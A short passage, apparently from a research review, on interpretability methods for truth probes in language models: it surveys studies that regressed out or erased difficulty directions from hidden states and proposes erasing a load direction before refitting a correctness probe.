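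No published study appears to have erased a difficulty or load direction from the hidden states and then refitted a truth probe. Subhnil and colleagues regressed length, difficulty and problem source out of a probe's score. This leaves the hidden states unchanged and can't reveal a truth signal that the original probe missed. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* erased a difficulty direction and compared it with 100 random directions of equal size. But it measured the shape of the path that hidden states take during reasoning, not a truth probe, and that shape was still related to difficulty after the erasure.

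Bulut and Miglani and colleagues centred the hidden states within each question. For difficulty, this is already a broader version of the test, because it also removes the load in the prompt, but it needs several attempts at each question.

Researchers could test load without those repeated attempts. They could average the difference in hidden states between the low-load and high-load versions of Gupta and colleagues' prompts, which gives a load direction that the problem's own difficulty can't affect. They could then erase that direction and refit a correctness probe on the same prompts.
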